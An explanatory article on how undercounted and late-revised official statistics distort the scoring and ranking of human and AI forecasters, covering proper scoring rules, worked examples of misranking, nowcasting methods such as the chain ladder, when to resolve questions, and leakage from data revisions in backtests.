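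The audit could catch only misreadings of the source. The expert and the agents applied the same rules to the same official figures, so any error in those figures appeared in both sets of answers. In the measles example, such an audit would catch an agent that took 450 cases from an old news story when the ministry's website showed 540. It would not reveal that another 460 people had caught measles, so a resolver could have an error rate of zero even if its source missed nearly half of all cases.

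The instructions for writing the questions also steered the models towards one agency's early count, though they were sensible for a test with a deadline. Bosse and colleagues told the models that conclusive data sometimes come out much later, so they should ask only about things that people could know by 31 December. The researchers also preferred questions with a single source that a person could check in about ten minutes.

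One resulting question was whether the CDC would report at least 2,000 measles cases for 2025 by 31 December. CIDRAP's *Bhattacharya urges measles vaccination as US activity increases* (2026) puts the year's total at more than 2,000, close enough to the threshold that the speed of reporting in December could affect the answer. Another question compared Guatemala's reported homicides for January to November 2025 with those for the same months of 2024. Late reports for 2024 had had an extra year to arrive.

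### The case for official numbers

Question writers have good reasons to use official figures. Anyone can look them up, and they usually appear soon enough for a tournament or a market to settle. They also leave people with money at stake little room to argue, although Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has still had mistaken and controversial resolutions.

Resolving a question on the true count would be much harder. Estimates of the measles outbreak on the Utah-Arizona border ranged from three to at least 6.5 times its known size. A platform would have to pick one estimate, and forecasters would then be predicting which method the platform preferred. Some people also need the official figure itself. An investor who trades on the morning the unemployment rate comes out cares about that morning's figure, even if the statistics agency revises it a month later.

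Defenders of current practice can go further and deny that the score contains any error. If a question is about how many cases the CDC will report, a forecaster should predict that number. Someone who answers with the number of infections has misread the question and deserves a worse score. On this view, the undercount is one more fact that a good forecaster should know, and the ranking is fair because everyone works under the same rules.

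The defence is right that a good score on such a question is valid evidence of skill at predicting the record. It is easy to mistake that for evidence of knowledge about the world. Karger and colleagues write that all ForecastBench questions are "ultimately resolved to ground truth", which for a question about protests means the latest figure in ACLED.

The difference between predicting the official record and predicting what actually happened matters more for some sources than for others. The closing share price that Yahoo! Finance publishes is the price itself, and a chess player's official rating is whatever the chess federation lists, so the two tasks are practically the same. But infections and protests happen whether or not anyone records them, so the recorded count can differ from the true one. ForecastBench's overall score combines share prices and chess ratings with counts of protests,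 which means a high score could come mostly from questions where this difference doesn't arise.

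## What a proper scoring rule rewards when the count is too low

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only about how the question will resolve. If the database used to resolve it misses events, a forecaster who reports how likely an event is to happen is penalized, and can score worse than a forecaster who knows nothing.

### A single event

Suppose an armed group has a probability q = 0.7 of attacking a certain village next month. A forecasting question about the attack resolves according to a conflict database that records each attack with probability a = 0.6 and never lists one that did not happen. The question therefore resolves Yes with probability aq = 0.42.

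The expected Brier score of a forecast p is the same as for an ordinary question, with aq in place of q:

(p − aq)² + aq(1 − aq).

The expected Brier score is lowest at p = aq = 0.42, where it equals aq(1 − aq) = 0.2436. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance of an attack on the village at 0.7 scores, on average, (0.7 − 0.42)² = 0.0784 above that minimum. One who says 0.5 is wrong about both the chance of an attack and the chance that the database records one, but scores only (0.5 − 0.42)² = 0.0064 above it.

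| Forecast | Expected Brier score against what happened | Expected Brier score against the database |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.322 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.42 | 0.288 | 0.244 |

Lower scores are better, so scoring against the database reverses the order of the three forecasts. Any forecast between 0.14 and 0.70 outranks the correct one, because it lies closer to 0.42. In general, the range runs from (2a − 1)q to q. If a is below one half, as every estimate for the measles outbreak on the Utah-Arizona border implies, the range includes zero, so a forecast that the event is impossible would outrank the correct one.

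Asking more questions makes it more likely that the forecasters will be ranked in the wrong order. Over 100 independent questions like this one, the forecaster who says 0.7 beats the one who says 0.5 only if more than 60 resolve Yes. The expected number is 42, and the chance of getting more than 60 is about one in 10,000. Of the questions that resolve No, 48 per cent are about villages the group did attack.

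Much smaller undercounts matter when forecasters' scores are close. In the October standings on ForecastBench, superforecasters and the best AI systems were about 0.0006 apart in Brier score. If a database missed 3.5 per cent of events, a forecaster who ignored the undercount would score worse by the same amount on questions with q = 0.7.

The logarithmic score also has its optimum at 0.42. On average, forecasting 0.7 scores 0.168 worse than forecasting 0.42, and forecasting 0.5 scores 0.013 worse. On Metaculus' scale, these differences are 16.8 and 1.3 points per question, compared with a gap of 0.26 points between the best bots and the professionals in summer 2026. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call this difference the divergence between the forecast and the distribution of outcomes. For any strictly proper score, the divergence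 is zero only if the forecast matches that distribution.

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proves that the Brier score stays strictly proper when a stand-in replaces the outcome if and only if the stand-in's average value equals the event's true probability. The paper's aim was to score long-range questions, such as whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030, without waiting for the answer. The database entry doesn't meet this condition, because it averages 0.42 instead of 0.7. To raise the average to 0.7 without recording the attacks it missed, the database would have to record false attacks on 93 per cent of the villages that the group spared.

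Witkowski and colleagues used an average of other people's forecasts as a stand-in for the outcome. They thought its slight bias would rarely tempt forecasters to misreport, because forecasters would have to know the bias to exploit it. The bias in official records is easier to learn and exploit, because anyone can see how often past questions about a source resolved Yes, and researchers often publish estimates of what the source misses.

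### Counts and thresholds

Many questions ask how many events occur. A common model for this count is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently at some average rate. If the mean is λ, the standard deviation is √λ. When an agency independently records each event with probability a, the recorded count is also Poisson, with mean aλ.

Suppose one forecaster gives the correct distribution for the true count, and another gives the correct distribution for the recorded count. The logarithm of the probability that a Poisson distribution with mean μ gives to a count r is

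r ln μ − μ − ln r!.

Setting μ to aλ and then to λ, and subtracting, shows that the forecaster of the record leads by r ln a + λ(1 − a) when the agency records r events. Since r averages aλ, the expected lead is

λ(1 − a + a ln a).

With λ = 100 and a = 0.6, the lead is 100 × (0.4 − 0.3065) = 9.35 nats (natural-log units). The forecaster of the true count therefore typically gave the published figure a probability about 11,500 times smaller than the other forecaster did.

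The penalty for forecasting the true count is proportional to λ, so a small undercount can produce a large penalty when counts are high. If an agency misses 5 per cent of events, the forecaster of the true count loses 0.13 nats when λ is 100 and 12.7 nats when λ is 10,000. At the higher count, a Poisson forecast has a standard deviation of only 1 per cent of its mean, so a 5 per cent shortfall is five standard deviations below the mean.

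Few forecasters would give such a narrow distribution in practice, and a wider one reduces the penalty. Suppose a third forecaster gives a lognormal distribution with a median of 100 and an 80 per cent interval from 53 to 190. Against the true count, this forecaster averages −4.8, worse than the −3.7 of the forecaster with the correct Poisson distribution. Against the recorded count, the third forecaster averages −4.9 and the Poisson forecaster −12.8. The undercount hardly affects the third forecaster's score because 60 is within their 80 per cent interval.

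The weighted interval score penalises the same miss less steeply. The forecaster who predicts the true count gives a median of 100 and an 80 per cent interval from 87 to 113. The one who predicts the record gives a median of 60 and an 80 per cent interval from 50 to 70. If the agency publishes exactly 60, the first forecaster still scores far worse, at 33.1 against 1.3.

When the count is turned into a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who is right about the true count can get almost the worst possible score. Suppose the question is whether there will be more than 80 events, and the probability of passing 80 is 97.7 per cent for the true count but 0.6 per cent for the recorded count. The question will almost certainly resolve No, and a forecaster who said 97.7 per cent will then get a Brier score of 0.95, where the worst possible is 1.

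The undercount does little harm at thresholds of 40 or 130, because both the true and recorded counts will almost surely fall between those values. It does harm when the threshold is near or between the two means. A question writer who wants an uncertain outcome will probably choose a threshold near the usual recorded count, which here is 60. The true count would pass that threshold about 99,999 times in 100,000.

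### Calibration and knowledge of the source

A calibration plot shows the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and the share of questions that resolved Yes on the vertical axis. The points for a well-calibrated forecaster lie along the diagonal. Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated about what happens in the world, but each event that happens has only a 60 per cent chance of being recorded in the database. Their points then lie on a line from the origin with a slope of 0.6. Questions they put at 10 per cent resolve Yes 6 per cent of the time, and questions they put at 90 per cent resolve Yes 54 per cent of the time.

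The undercount keeps the whole calibration line below the diagonal. In the usual form of overconfidence, the line crosses the diagonal, because unlikely events happen more often than forecast and likely ones less often. But a forecaster who exaggerated every probability by two thirds would produce the same line as the undercount even with a perfect database, so the plot cannot show whether the error is in the forecasts or the database.

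*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) isolated the part of the Brier score that comes from systematic bias in a set of human forecasts, and found that it was 0.0023 or roughly 0.011, depending on the kind of event. If the ascertainment rate is a and forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, the undercount contributes (1 − a)²/3 on average, or 0.053 when a is 0.6. An ascertainment rate of 0.82 would produce 0.011 through no fault of the forecaster.

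Pooling different sources makes the plot harder to read. Suppose half of a forecaster's questions resolve on share prices, which are complete, and half on a database with a = 0.6. If both halves have the same mix of probabilities, the combined line has a slope of 0.8, which is wrong for both halves. Multiplying every forecast by 0.8 would halve the average penalty and put the combined points on the diagonal, but it would make the share-price forecasts worse, because they were already calibrated.

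Undercounting also favours forecasters who have studied the source. Suppose half the villages in a region face a 90 per cent chance of attack and half face a 50 per cent chance, but the source records only 60 per cent of attacks, so the probabilities of a recorded attack are 0.54 and 0.30. Anna can tell the villages apart and reports 0.9 and 0.5. Ben cannot, but he has noticed that 42 per cent of these questions resolve Yes, so he always says 0.42. The average squared gap between forecast and recorded probability is (0.36² + 0.20²)/2 = 0.085 for Anna and 0.12² = 0.014 for Ben, so Ben gets the better score. Training a model on this score would push it away from Anna's answers.

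If Anna learned the database's ascertainment rate, she could report 0.54 and 0.30 and would beat Ben, which supports the view that a good forecaster should know the undercount too. But she would lead by only 0.0144, whereas with a complete database she would lead someone who said 0.7 every time by 0.04. When forecasters multiply their probabilities by the ascertainment rate a, each one's loss changes from (p − q)² to a²(p − q)², so at a = 0.6 any difference in their knowledge of the world counts for only 36 per cent as much. For events with q = 0.7, it would take about 3.2 times as many questions to tell two such forecasters apart with the same confidence.

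### When a ranking survives bad data

Economists have studied a similar problem in forecasts of volatility, the variance of an asset's returns, which nobody can observe directly. They compare the forecasts with a measurable proxy, such as the square of the day's return, which is often far from the true variance on any one day but is right on average. Hansen and Lunde (2006), in *Consistent ranking of volatility models*, found a sufficient condition for a loss function (a score where lower is better) to rank forecasts in the same order with such a proxy as with the true variance. Squared error meets this condition. Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, then identified the loss functions that preserve the ranking.

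A little algebra shows why. If the published number is y, the difference between the squared errors of forecasts x₁ and x₂ is

(y − x₁)² − (y − x₂)² = x₁² − x₂² − 2y(x₁ − x₂).

The term y² has cancelled, so the expected difference depends only on the average of y. Random errors that average out leave it unchanged.

Suppose a country has 100 cases of a disease every week. In most weeks its ministry publishes 60 cases, but in one week in ten, chosen at random, it clears a backlog and publishes 460, so the published figure averages 100. One forecaster always predicts 100 and another always predicts 65. Their average squared errors are 14,400 and 15,625, and the gap of 1,225 is the same as it would be if the ministry published 100 every week.

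Other scores can reverse the forecasters' ranking even though the figure is right on average. In the same example, the average absolute error is 72 for the forecaster who says 100 and 44 for the one who says 65, because absolute error is smallest at the median, which is 60. Patton found similar distortions in volatility forecasts. If an analyst compares square roots instead of variances, uses the squared daily return as the proxy and assumes normally distributed returns, the forecast with the best expected score is 0.64 times the true variance. Measuring returns every five minutes raises this to about 0.99.

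Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, proved that when reporting errors average out to zero, only rankings of mean forecasts are sure to stay correct. Rankings of median and other quantile forecasts are safe only if the reported value has the same distribution as the true value. The weighted interval score uses a median and other quantiles, so it can misrank epidemic forecasters even if late reports and backlogs cancel out.

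Noise that averages out also makes good forecasters harder to identify. Hoga and Dimitriadis compared professional forecasts of US economic growth made at different lead times. They found stronger evidence that the more recent forecasts were better when they used a more precise measure of growth.

Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, found that two scores whose rankings are protected from noise can still produce completely contradictory rankings. The results that establish this protection therefore don't settle which score to use.

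### Why an undercount breaks the condition

All these results require the proxy to be unbiased, meaning that the published number and the true one must have the same expected value given all the information available at the time of the forecast. Hoga and Dimitriadis consider this a natural requirement, because otherwise forecasters could predict the average error in advance. Forecasters can do this with an undercount. If a ministry has recorded about 60 per cent of cases for years, anyone who knows this can predict that next week's figure will be about 40 per cent too low.

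Suppose the ministry in the example never clears its backlog and publishes 60 every week. The forecaster who correctly says 100 now has a squared error of 40² = 1,600, and the one who says 65 has a squared error of 5² = 25. The better forecaster, who led by 1,225 when the backlogs were erratic, now trails by 1,575 under the same score.

Nagata and Oya (2012), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic*, found the same weakness in financial data. A common proxy for volatility adds up squared returns over short intervals, but the mechanics of trading distort these returns and bias the proxy. Nagata and Oya showed that this bias can produce wrong rankings even under the losses Patton had found safe.

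Under squared error, the forecast closer to the average count has the better expected score. An undercount therefore reverses the ranking of two forecasts only if their midpoint lies between the average recorded count and the average true count. If those averages are 60 and 100, forecasts of 65 and 100 have a midpoint of 82.5, so their ranking reverses. Forecasts of 30 and 50 have a midpoint of 40, so 50 is the better forecast against either count. The same rule applies to Brier scores on a yes-or-no question, with the recorded probability aq and the true probability q as the limits.

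Forecasters who are all far too low, or all far too high, therefore keep their order. But a very good forecaster of the true count forecasts close to λ, so almost any competitor who is somewhat too low will bring the midpoint between their two forecasts into the range where the order reverses.

### A constant ascertainment rate

When a is the same for every event, the record still reliably shows which events are more likely. Machine-learning researchers study this situation as learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list diagnosed diseases but rarely the ones a patient does not have. If every true case has the same chance, a, of being recorded, the probability of a recorded case is a times the probability of a true one. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change the order, so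 the village most likely to appear in the database is also the one most likely to be attacked.

A score that depends only on this order can therefore rank forecasters correctly. One such score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not. Suppose 48 per cent of the No answers are missed events, as in the village example. A recorded event has a higher forecast than a missed one half the time, since both are random draws from the events that happened. A forecaster with a true AUC of 0.80 then scores 0.52 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.656, and one with a true AUC of 0.70 scores 0.604, so the better forecaster still leads, but by 0.052 instead of 0.10.

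AUC ignores the size of the probabilities, so a forecaster could divide every forecast by ten and keep the same AUC. This makes AUC of little help to someone who needs to know whether a risk is 5 per cent or 50 per cent.

The Brier score also keeps forecasters in the same order if they all know a and multiply their forecasts by it, because every loss shrinks by the same factor, a². The logarithmic score does not guarantee this. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with a true probability of 0.7 and forecasts of 0.79 and 0.6. The forecast of 0.79 is closer and gets the better Brier score, but 0.6 does slightly better on the logarithmic score, with a loss of 0.0216 against 0.0223.

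Now suppose the database records 60 per cent of events and both forecasters correct for this perfectly. The recorded probability is 0.42, and their forecasts become 0.474 and 0.36. The Brier score still favours the first forecaster, but now the logarithmic score does too, with a penalty of 0.0059 against 0.0076. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Here the undercount reverses the ranking within a single score, although neither forecaster's knowledge of the world has changed.

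### An ascertainment rate that varies

When a varies between events, recorded frequencies can put events in the wrong order of likelihood. Suppose a city has a 50 per cent chance of an attack and a remote district has a 70 per cent chance. Because the city has journalists, the database records 90 per cent of attacks there, but it records only 40 per cent of those in the district. The probability of a recorded attack is then 0.45 in the city and 0.28 in the district. AUC no longer helps, because it penalises a forecaster who correctly ranks the district as more dangerous.

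Bekker and Davis note that researchers can correct for the recording probability if they know how it varies, but otherwise they need further assumptions. Ranking cases by the probability of a recorded event still puts them in the right order if the likelier events are also more likely to be recorded. That could be true of a disease whose clearest cases are the easiest to diagnose, but it isn't true when violence keeps observers away from the most dangerous places.

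Weather forecasters have a similar problem with rain gauges. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, model measured rainfall as the true amount multiplied by a random factor. They find that the ordinary logarithmic score centres on the wrong value when it is computed from these measurements. They alter the score to allow for the measurement error, which requires a model of how the factor varies.

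When a, the share of cases recorded, varies over time, anyone forecasting the official count also has to predict how completely the agency will record cases. Suppose the true count is Poisson with a mean of 100, and the ministry will record either 40 or 80 per cent of cases next month, depending on whether it closes a laboratory. If the two are equally likely, a averages 0.6, but a Poisson forecast with a mean of 60 does poorly because the published number will probably be near 40 or near 80. On average, it scores about 2.7 nats worse than a forecast that gives equal weight to both possibilities. A forecaster who knows in advance whether the laboratory will close can score about 3.4 nats better on average than the forecast centred on 60, without learning anything new about the disease.

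## Estimating reports that have not yet arrived

In the hypothetical measles outbreak, the ministry had published 450 March cases by 7 April and 600 by the autumn. Someone who knew how quickly its clinics usually report could have predicted in April that the count would reach 600. Epidemiologists call this kind of estimate a nowcast. Nowcasts help forecasters because an uncorrected recent count often looks like the start of a decline. The same data on reporting delays also help people who write forecasting questions decide how long to wait before declaring an answer.

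Reporting delays vary a lot between diseases. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting delays*, cite delays of about eight days for measles and two to three weeks for hepatitis B. When they estimated and removed the delays in data from the first COVID-19 wave, the error of a simple epidemic forecast fell by up to 50 per cent.

### The reporting triangle

An agency can count cases by the date of the report or by the date of an event, such as the first symptoms or a hospital admission. Counts by report date are complete at once, but one day's count can mix new infections with a backlog from last month. Counts by event date follow the outbreak itself, but the most recent ones are incomplete.

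*Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a project that sorts virus samples by the day a clinic collected them. Laboratories tend to report the genetic sequences weeks later, so the project asks forecasters for predictions about the previous 31 days as well as the next 10.

The reporting triangle is a table with a row for each event date and a column for each delay. This invented example covers three weeks of an outbreak:

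| Week of illness | Reported in first week | Added in second week | Added in third week | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 36 | not yet known | 96 |
| 3 | 80 | not yet known | not yet known | 80 |

In the first column, where every week is the same age, the counts rise from 50 to 60 to 80. The published totals fall from 100 to 96 to 80 because the first week has had three weeks to collect reports and the third has had only one.

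To fill the empty corner, a statistician works out how much earlier weeks grew as they aged. Weeks 1 and 2 had 50 + 60 = 110 reports after one week and 80 + 96 = 176 after two, so counts grow by a factor of 176/110 = 1.6 in their second week. Only week 1 has reached its third week, and it grew from 80 to 100, a factor of 1.25. If no reports arrive after the third week, the nowcasts are:

- Week 1: 100
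- Week 2: 96 × 1.25 = 120
- Week 3: 80 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 160

The outbreak is growing, and faster than before. A forecaster who extended the published totals would have predicted a further fall.

This calculation is called the chain ladder. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) traces it to insurance, where companies have to set money aside for past accidents that customers have not yet claimed for.

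The growth factors also give the delay distribution, which is the share of reports that arrive after each delay. A count that will grow by a factor of 1.6 × 1.25 = 2 is half complete, so 50 per cent of reports arrive in the first week, 30 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. Week 1, the only complete row, has the same shares. In real data the shares differ between rows, and a statistician can either use only the complete rows or include the newer, partial ones. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested both options on German COVID-19 hospital admissions. Leaving out the partial rows made the weighted interval score 4 per cent worse, probably because those rows contain the latest information about delays.

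Partial rows are subject to right truncation, which means that a recent event appears in the data only if its report came quickly. Pooling all 276 reports in the table ignores this and gives a first-week share of 69 per cent (190 reports). Dividing 80 by 0.69 then gives a nowcast of 116 for week 3 instead of 160. The chain ladder avoids this error by calculating each factor only from rows old enough to have reached the delay it covers.

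### From one number to a range

The nowcast of 160 depends on very little data. If week 1 had gained 10 reports in its third week instead of 20, the last factor would have been 1.125 and the nowcast 144.

Chance affects a nowcast most when few reports have arrived. *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling* (Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle, 2022) reports that, in data on dengue fever in Puerto Rico, only about 5 per cent of the eventual cases were in the system within a week of diagnosis. For influenza-like illness in the United States, the first report contained roughly 70 to 90 per cent. If 100 cases will eventually be reported and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in the first week, the nowcast has a standard deviation of 44 cases. With an 80 per cent chance, the standard deviation is 5. Beesley and colleagues warn that forecasters who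 use a single corrected count in their models will produce intervals that are too narrow. They suggest drawing many plausible final counts and making a forecast from each.

Much of the statistical theory comes from AIDS surveillance in the 1980s and 1990s. The CDC had reported 33,350 cases by 31 March 1987, but Harris (1987) estimated in *Delay in Reporting Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* that doctors had diagnosed 42,670. About 70 per cent of reports took two months or more to arrive, and about 5 per cent took more than three years.

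J. F. Lawless published a general method for such data in 1994, and *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011* (Höhle and an der Heiden, 2014) restates it. For each delay d, the method estimates g(d), the share of reports with exactly that delay among all those with a delay of d or less. In the example, third-week reports are 20 of 100, so g is 0.2, and second-week reports are 66 of 176, so g is 0.375. The share that arrives within two weeks is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the share within one week is 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. The nowcast is the current count divided by the share expected so far, which gives the same 120 and 160 as the chain ladder. Lawless added an interval based on the normal distribution.

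Höhle and an der Heiden tested this method on an outbreak of *E. coli* from contaminated sprouts, which caused 855 cases of haemolytic-uraemic syndrome, a dangerous complication. Reports of each patient passed from the hospital through local and state health departments to the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. They recreated 330 nowcasts of daily hospital admissions and compared them with the final figures. The final figure fell outside Lawless's 95 per cent interval 16 per cent of the time. The method's normal approximation suits large counts, but many days had few patients. If no reports had arrived for a day, the method predicted zero admissions with complete certainty.

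Their alternative was a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values for the unknown quantities and narrows it as data arrive. One version treated admissions as counts and assumed that delays stayed the same throughout. Its 95 per cent intervals missed 5 per cent of the time, as they should.

A current Bayesian tool, epinowcast, estimates the outbreak and the delays together. *An application of nowcasting methods* describes a version for norovirus, a stomach bug, in which the expected number of cases grows or shrinks at a rate that can vary from day to day and by weekday. A lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow reports, then spreads each day's cases over the possible delays. The program searches for combinations of growth rates and delays that fit the triangle, and the spread among them gives the interval.

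Johnson and colleagues wanted a simpler method that health departments could run and researchers could use as a benchmark. They use the chain ladder for the central estimate and the method's past errors for the interval. To measure those errors, the program goes back to earlier dates, hides everything reported later, makes the nowcasts it would have made then and compares them with what was later reported. On the German admissions data, the method's 95 per cent intervals contained 96 per cent of the later figures.

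On norovirus data from England in the winter of 2023/24, epinowcast's weighted interval score was 11 per cent better than the chain ladder's, and the score of a model that fitted smooth curves to dates and delays was 35 per cent better. Repeating the previous week's count, the benchmark in an earlier comparison of these models, scored more than twice as badly as the chain ladder. Most of the improvement over that benchmark therefore comes from making any correction for delay, although a better model still helps.

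### Forecasting the revisions

Late reports can move a percentage, such as the share of COVID-19 tests that are positive, in either direction because they change both the number of positive tests and the total. Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, forecast the revised figure directly, without modelling how the outbreak spreads.

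Their system, Delphi-RF, learns from past revisions in each US state. Its inputs include the latest figure, the day of the week, and how much the figures from one day and one week earlier have changed since they first appeared. From these it estimates the median and other quantiles of what the figure will be after a fixed period. The researchers compared it with taking the latest published figure, averaged over seven days, as final. The table gives approximate relative errors for a version trained on 180 days of data.

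| Series | Days after the event | Error of latest figure | Error of Delphi-RF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed COVID-19 cases, Massachusetts | 1 | 1,189% | 13% |
| COVID-19 insurance claims | 14 | about 20% | 13% |
| COVID-19 share of insurance claims | 0 | 57% | 17% |
| Positive share of antigen tests | 0 | 14% | 7% |

The first row looks absurd because the later figure was typically about 13 times as high as the one published after one day. Nobody who knew the source would treat that early figure as complete, so the improvement from 57 to 17 per cent better shows what the system adds. The researchers also removed periods with prolonged reporting problems from the claims and antigen data. That is reasonable for studying ordinary revisions, but it leaves out some of the periods when a correction would be hardest.

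Delphi, the research group at Carnegie Mellon University behind the system, also measured revisions to the influenza and COVID-19 admissions that US hospitals reported between November 2024 and May 2025. Of 1,336 weekly influenza figures for states and territories, 17 per cent never changed. At least half were within 20 per cent of their latest value when they were four days old, but one took 174 days to get that close. Of the COVID-19 figures, 16 per cent never changed. These results probably understate the revisions, because Delphi compared every figure with the data available in May, when the newest figures had had little time to change.

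Most revisions were upwards, and the same places tended to have large ones for both diseases. Puerto Rico had the largest for each, and Washington, Oklahoma and Arizona were also near the top for both. A forecaster could learn these patterns from past data. A separate series on emergency department visits was also useful because, everywhere except Louisiana, its first release followed the eventual influenza admissions more closely than the first admissions figures did.

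Human judgment was less reliable. During the season, Delphi's forecasters replaced some suspicious figures with their own estimates. The estimate was closer to the later value than the original figure was in 8 of 23 cases for influenza and in 4 of 8 for COVID-19.

### When past delays mislead

All these methods assume that new reports will arrive about as fast as earlier ones did, or that the model can estimate how the speed has changed. A crisis can break that assumption by speeding reporting up or slowing it down. In the worked example, if clinics hired more staff in week 3 and sent 80 per cent of their reports in the first week instead of 50 per cent, the 80 reports would imply 100 cases, down from 120. The chain ladder would still give 160 and show rapid growth. If the clinics were overwhelmed instead and reported more slowly, its estimate would be too low.

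*Timeliness of Surveillance during Outbreak of Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infection* found that the median time from first symptoms to notification fell from 9 or 10 days to 5 during the German *E. coli* outbreak. On 23 May 2011, officials had asked health departments to pass on suspected cases without the usual quality checks. Höhle and an der Heiden built a second Bayesian model that allowed delays to change on that date and assumed that admissions followed a smooth curve. Its average score was 1.39, compared with 1.77 for the version with constant delays (lower is better). But it did no better early in the outbreak, when officials most needed to know the trend, because there was too little data for such a flexible model.

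A Bayesian version that ignored right truncation scored 1.79, almost as well as the version that corrected for it. Ignoring truncation makes delays look shorter than they are. Because delays really were getting shorter, this error partly offset the error from missing that change. In a simulated outbreak with constant delays, the corrected version did better at every delay tested.

Delphi-RF's errors grew during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, from November 2021 to February 2022. In this study, it had to wait up to 60 days for figures to settle before it could learn from them, and the wave changed reporting faster than that. Delays can also change when the mix of people falling ill changes. In the German COVID-19 data, reports took 3.7 days on average for children under five and 5.9 days for people aged 35 to 59. Using the national delay for the young children made the error score 2.28 times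 as high, mostly because the nowcasts were too high.

Counts can also fall. In the 2017–18 influenza season, Vermont's figures often fell as they aged. Many models treat each week's change as a number of new reports, which cannot be negative. Beesley and colleagues instead model the running total, which allows a first figure to be 110 per cent of the final one. This works if a state overcounts regularly. It would not have helped with Arizona, which halved all its past influenza admission counts and later restored them. A forecaster who treated the halved counts as a routine revision would have corrected figures that were already right.

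Holidays cause a temporary version of the same problem. If laboratories close for part of a week and first-week reports drop from 80 to 40, the chain ladder halves its nowcast even though just as many people are ill. The backlog then arrives in the second week and inflates the growth factor for later nowcasts. Statisticians can add terms for holidays and weekdays, but they need data to estimate each one. Using separate delays for each weekday improved Johnson and colleagues' nowcasts of German admissions by 7 per cent but made their norovirus nowcasts at least 26 per cent worse. These norovirus nowcasts were especially poor on 31 December and 7 January, possibly because of holiday reporting.

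### How long to wait before resolving a question

A question writer can use the delay distribution to decide when to take the answer from the official data. The writer finds past months whose counts have settled and divides each earlier published figure for a month by its settled count. This gives the share of reports that had arrived after each waiting time. The writer then picks the shortest wait at which, for example, 95 per cent of reports are in.

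In the measles province, 75 per cent of the recorded March cases had arrived after 7 days and 90 per cent after 30. If the missing share halves every 30 days from then on, the count reaches 95 per cent, or 570 cases, at the end of May. Waiting for 99 per cent would add 24 cases but take until early August, because the slowest clinics supply the last few per cent.

A writer who wants at least 95 per cent of reports to have arrived in nine months out of ten should use the wait that achieved this in nine of ten past months. A wait based on the average month may be too short about half the time. Calculating the wait from recent reports without correcting for truncation also makes it too short. In the worked triangle, 93 per cent of the reports received so far came within two weeks, but the true share is 80 per cent. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* suggests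 using the 95th percentile of observed delays as a guide to the longest delay a model should allow, but advises relying on knowledge of the reporting system, especially early in an outbreak.

The 95 per cent rule requires very different waits for different diseases. Massachusetts had received more than 90 per cent of its COVID-19 case reports within a week, while the AIDS reports of the 1980s would have required a wait of about three years. US cancer registries allowed up to 19 months before releasing their data, and Midthune, Fay and colleagues still modelled the reports that arrived later in *Modeling Reporting Delays and Reporting Corrections in Cancer Registry Data*. Tang and colleagues accepted about 90 per cent and never waited more than 60 days, because a longer wait would have meant training their system on older data.

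Tournaments face a similar trade-off. AI forecasters have been improving so quickly that a score arriving many months late may be for a system its maker has already replaced.

How long to wait also depends on the threshold. A question about whether the ministry will report more than 580 cases would resolve No at the end of May, when the count is 570, although the count later reaches 600. A question about more than 700 cases could safely have resolved in April. A platform could therefore take the answer from the ministry's figure and use a nowcast only to decide when to resolve. It would resolve the question once the nowcast put the chance of a reversal below 1 per cent, or at a fixed deadline if that came first. A bad nowcast could still end the wait too early, so the platform would first need to test the method on past revisions.

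Neither waiting nor nowcasting recovers the 400 measles cases that never enter the record. If reporting delays were the same, a province with 1,000 cases and an ascertainment rate of 0.6 would, on average, produce the same reporting triangle as a province with 2,000 cases and a rate of 0.3. The nowcast would be 600 for both, and data on delays could not distinguish them.

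## Data revisions in tests of AI forecasters

Researchers often test a forecasting method on a season that is already over, by hiding the data after some past date and having the method predict the hidden part. But if the agency has since revised its figures, the visible part contains numbers that nobody had on that date. The method then has an advantage over people who forecast live, even though it never sees the outcome.

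Suppose the ministry in the measles province recorded 500 cases for February. On 7 April its website showed 450 for March, so the outbreak seemed to be shrinking. By the autumn the March figure had risen to 600, so the outbreak had been growing. A simple forecasting method multiplies the latest month's count by its ratio to the previous month's count. On 7 April it would have predicted 450 × 450/500 = 405 cases for April. With the autumn data, it predicts 600 × 600/500 = 720. If the ministry eventually records 700 cases for April, the method misses by 295 in live use and by 20 in a test that uses the autumn data.

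Using 700 as the answer is fair in both cases. The tester can take the answer from as late a vintage of the data as they like, provided every forecaster is scored against the same one. But the data given to the method must come from the vintage that was available on the forecast date. Statisticians call the use of later information leakage.

The same rule applies to training examples. Ahmed rebuilds each past example as it looked on its date, and trains the model only on answers that had been published by the time it makes its forecast. If the answer is the value 180 days after first publication, a model that forecasts on 1 December can learn only from figures that first appeared by early June.

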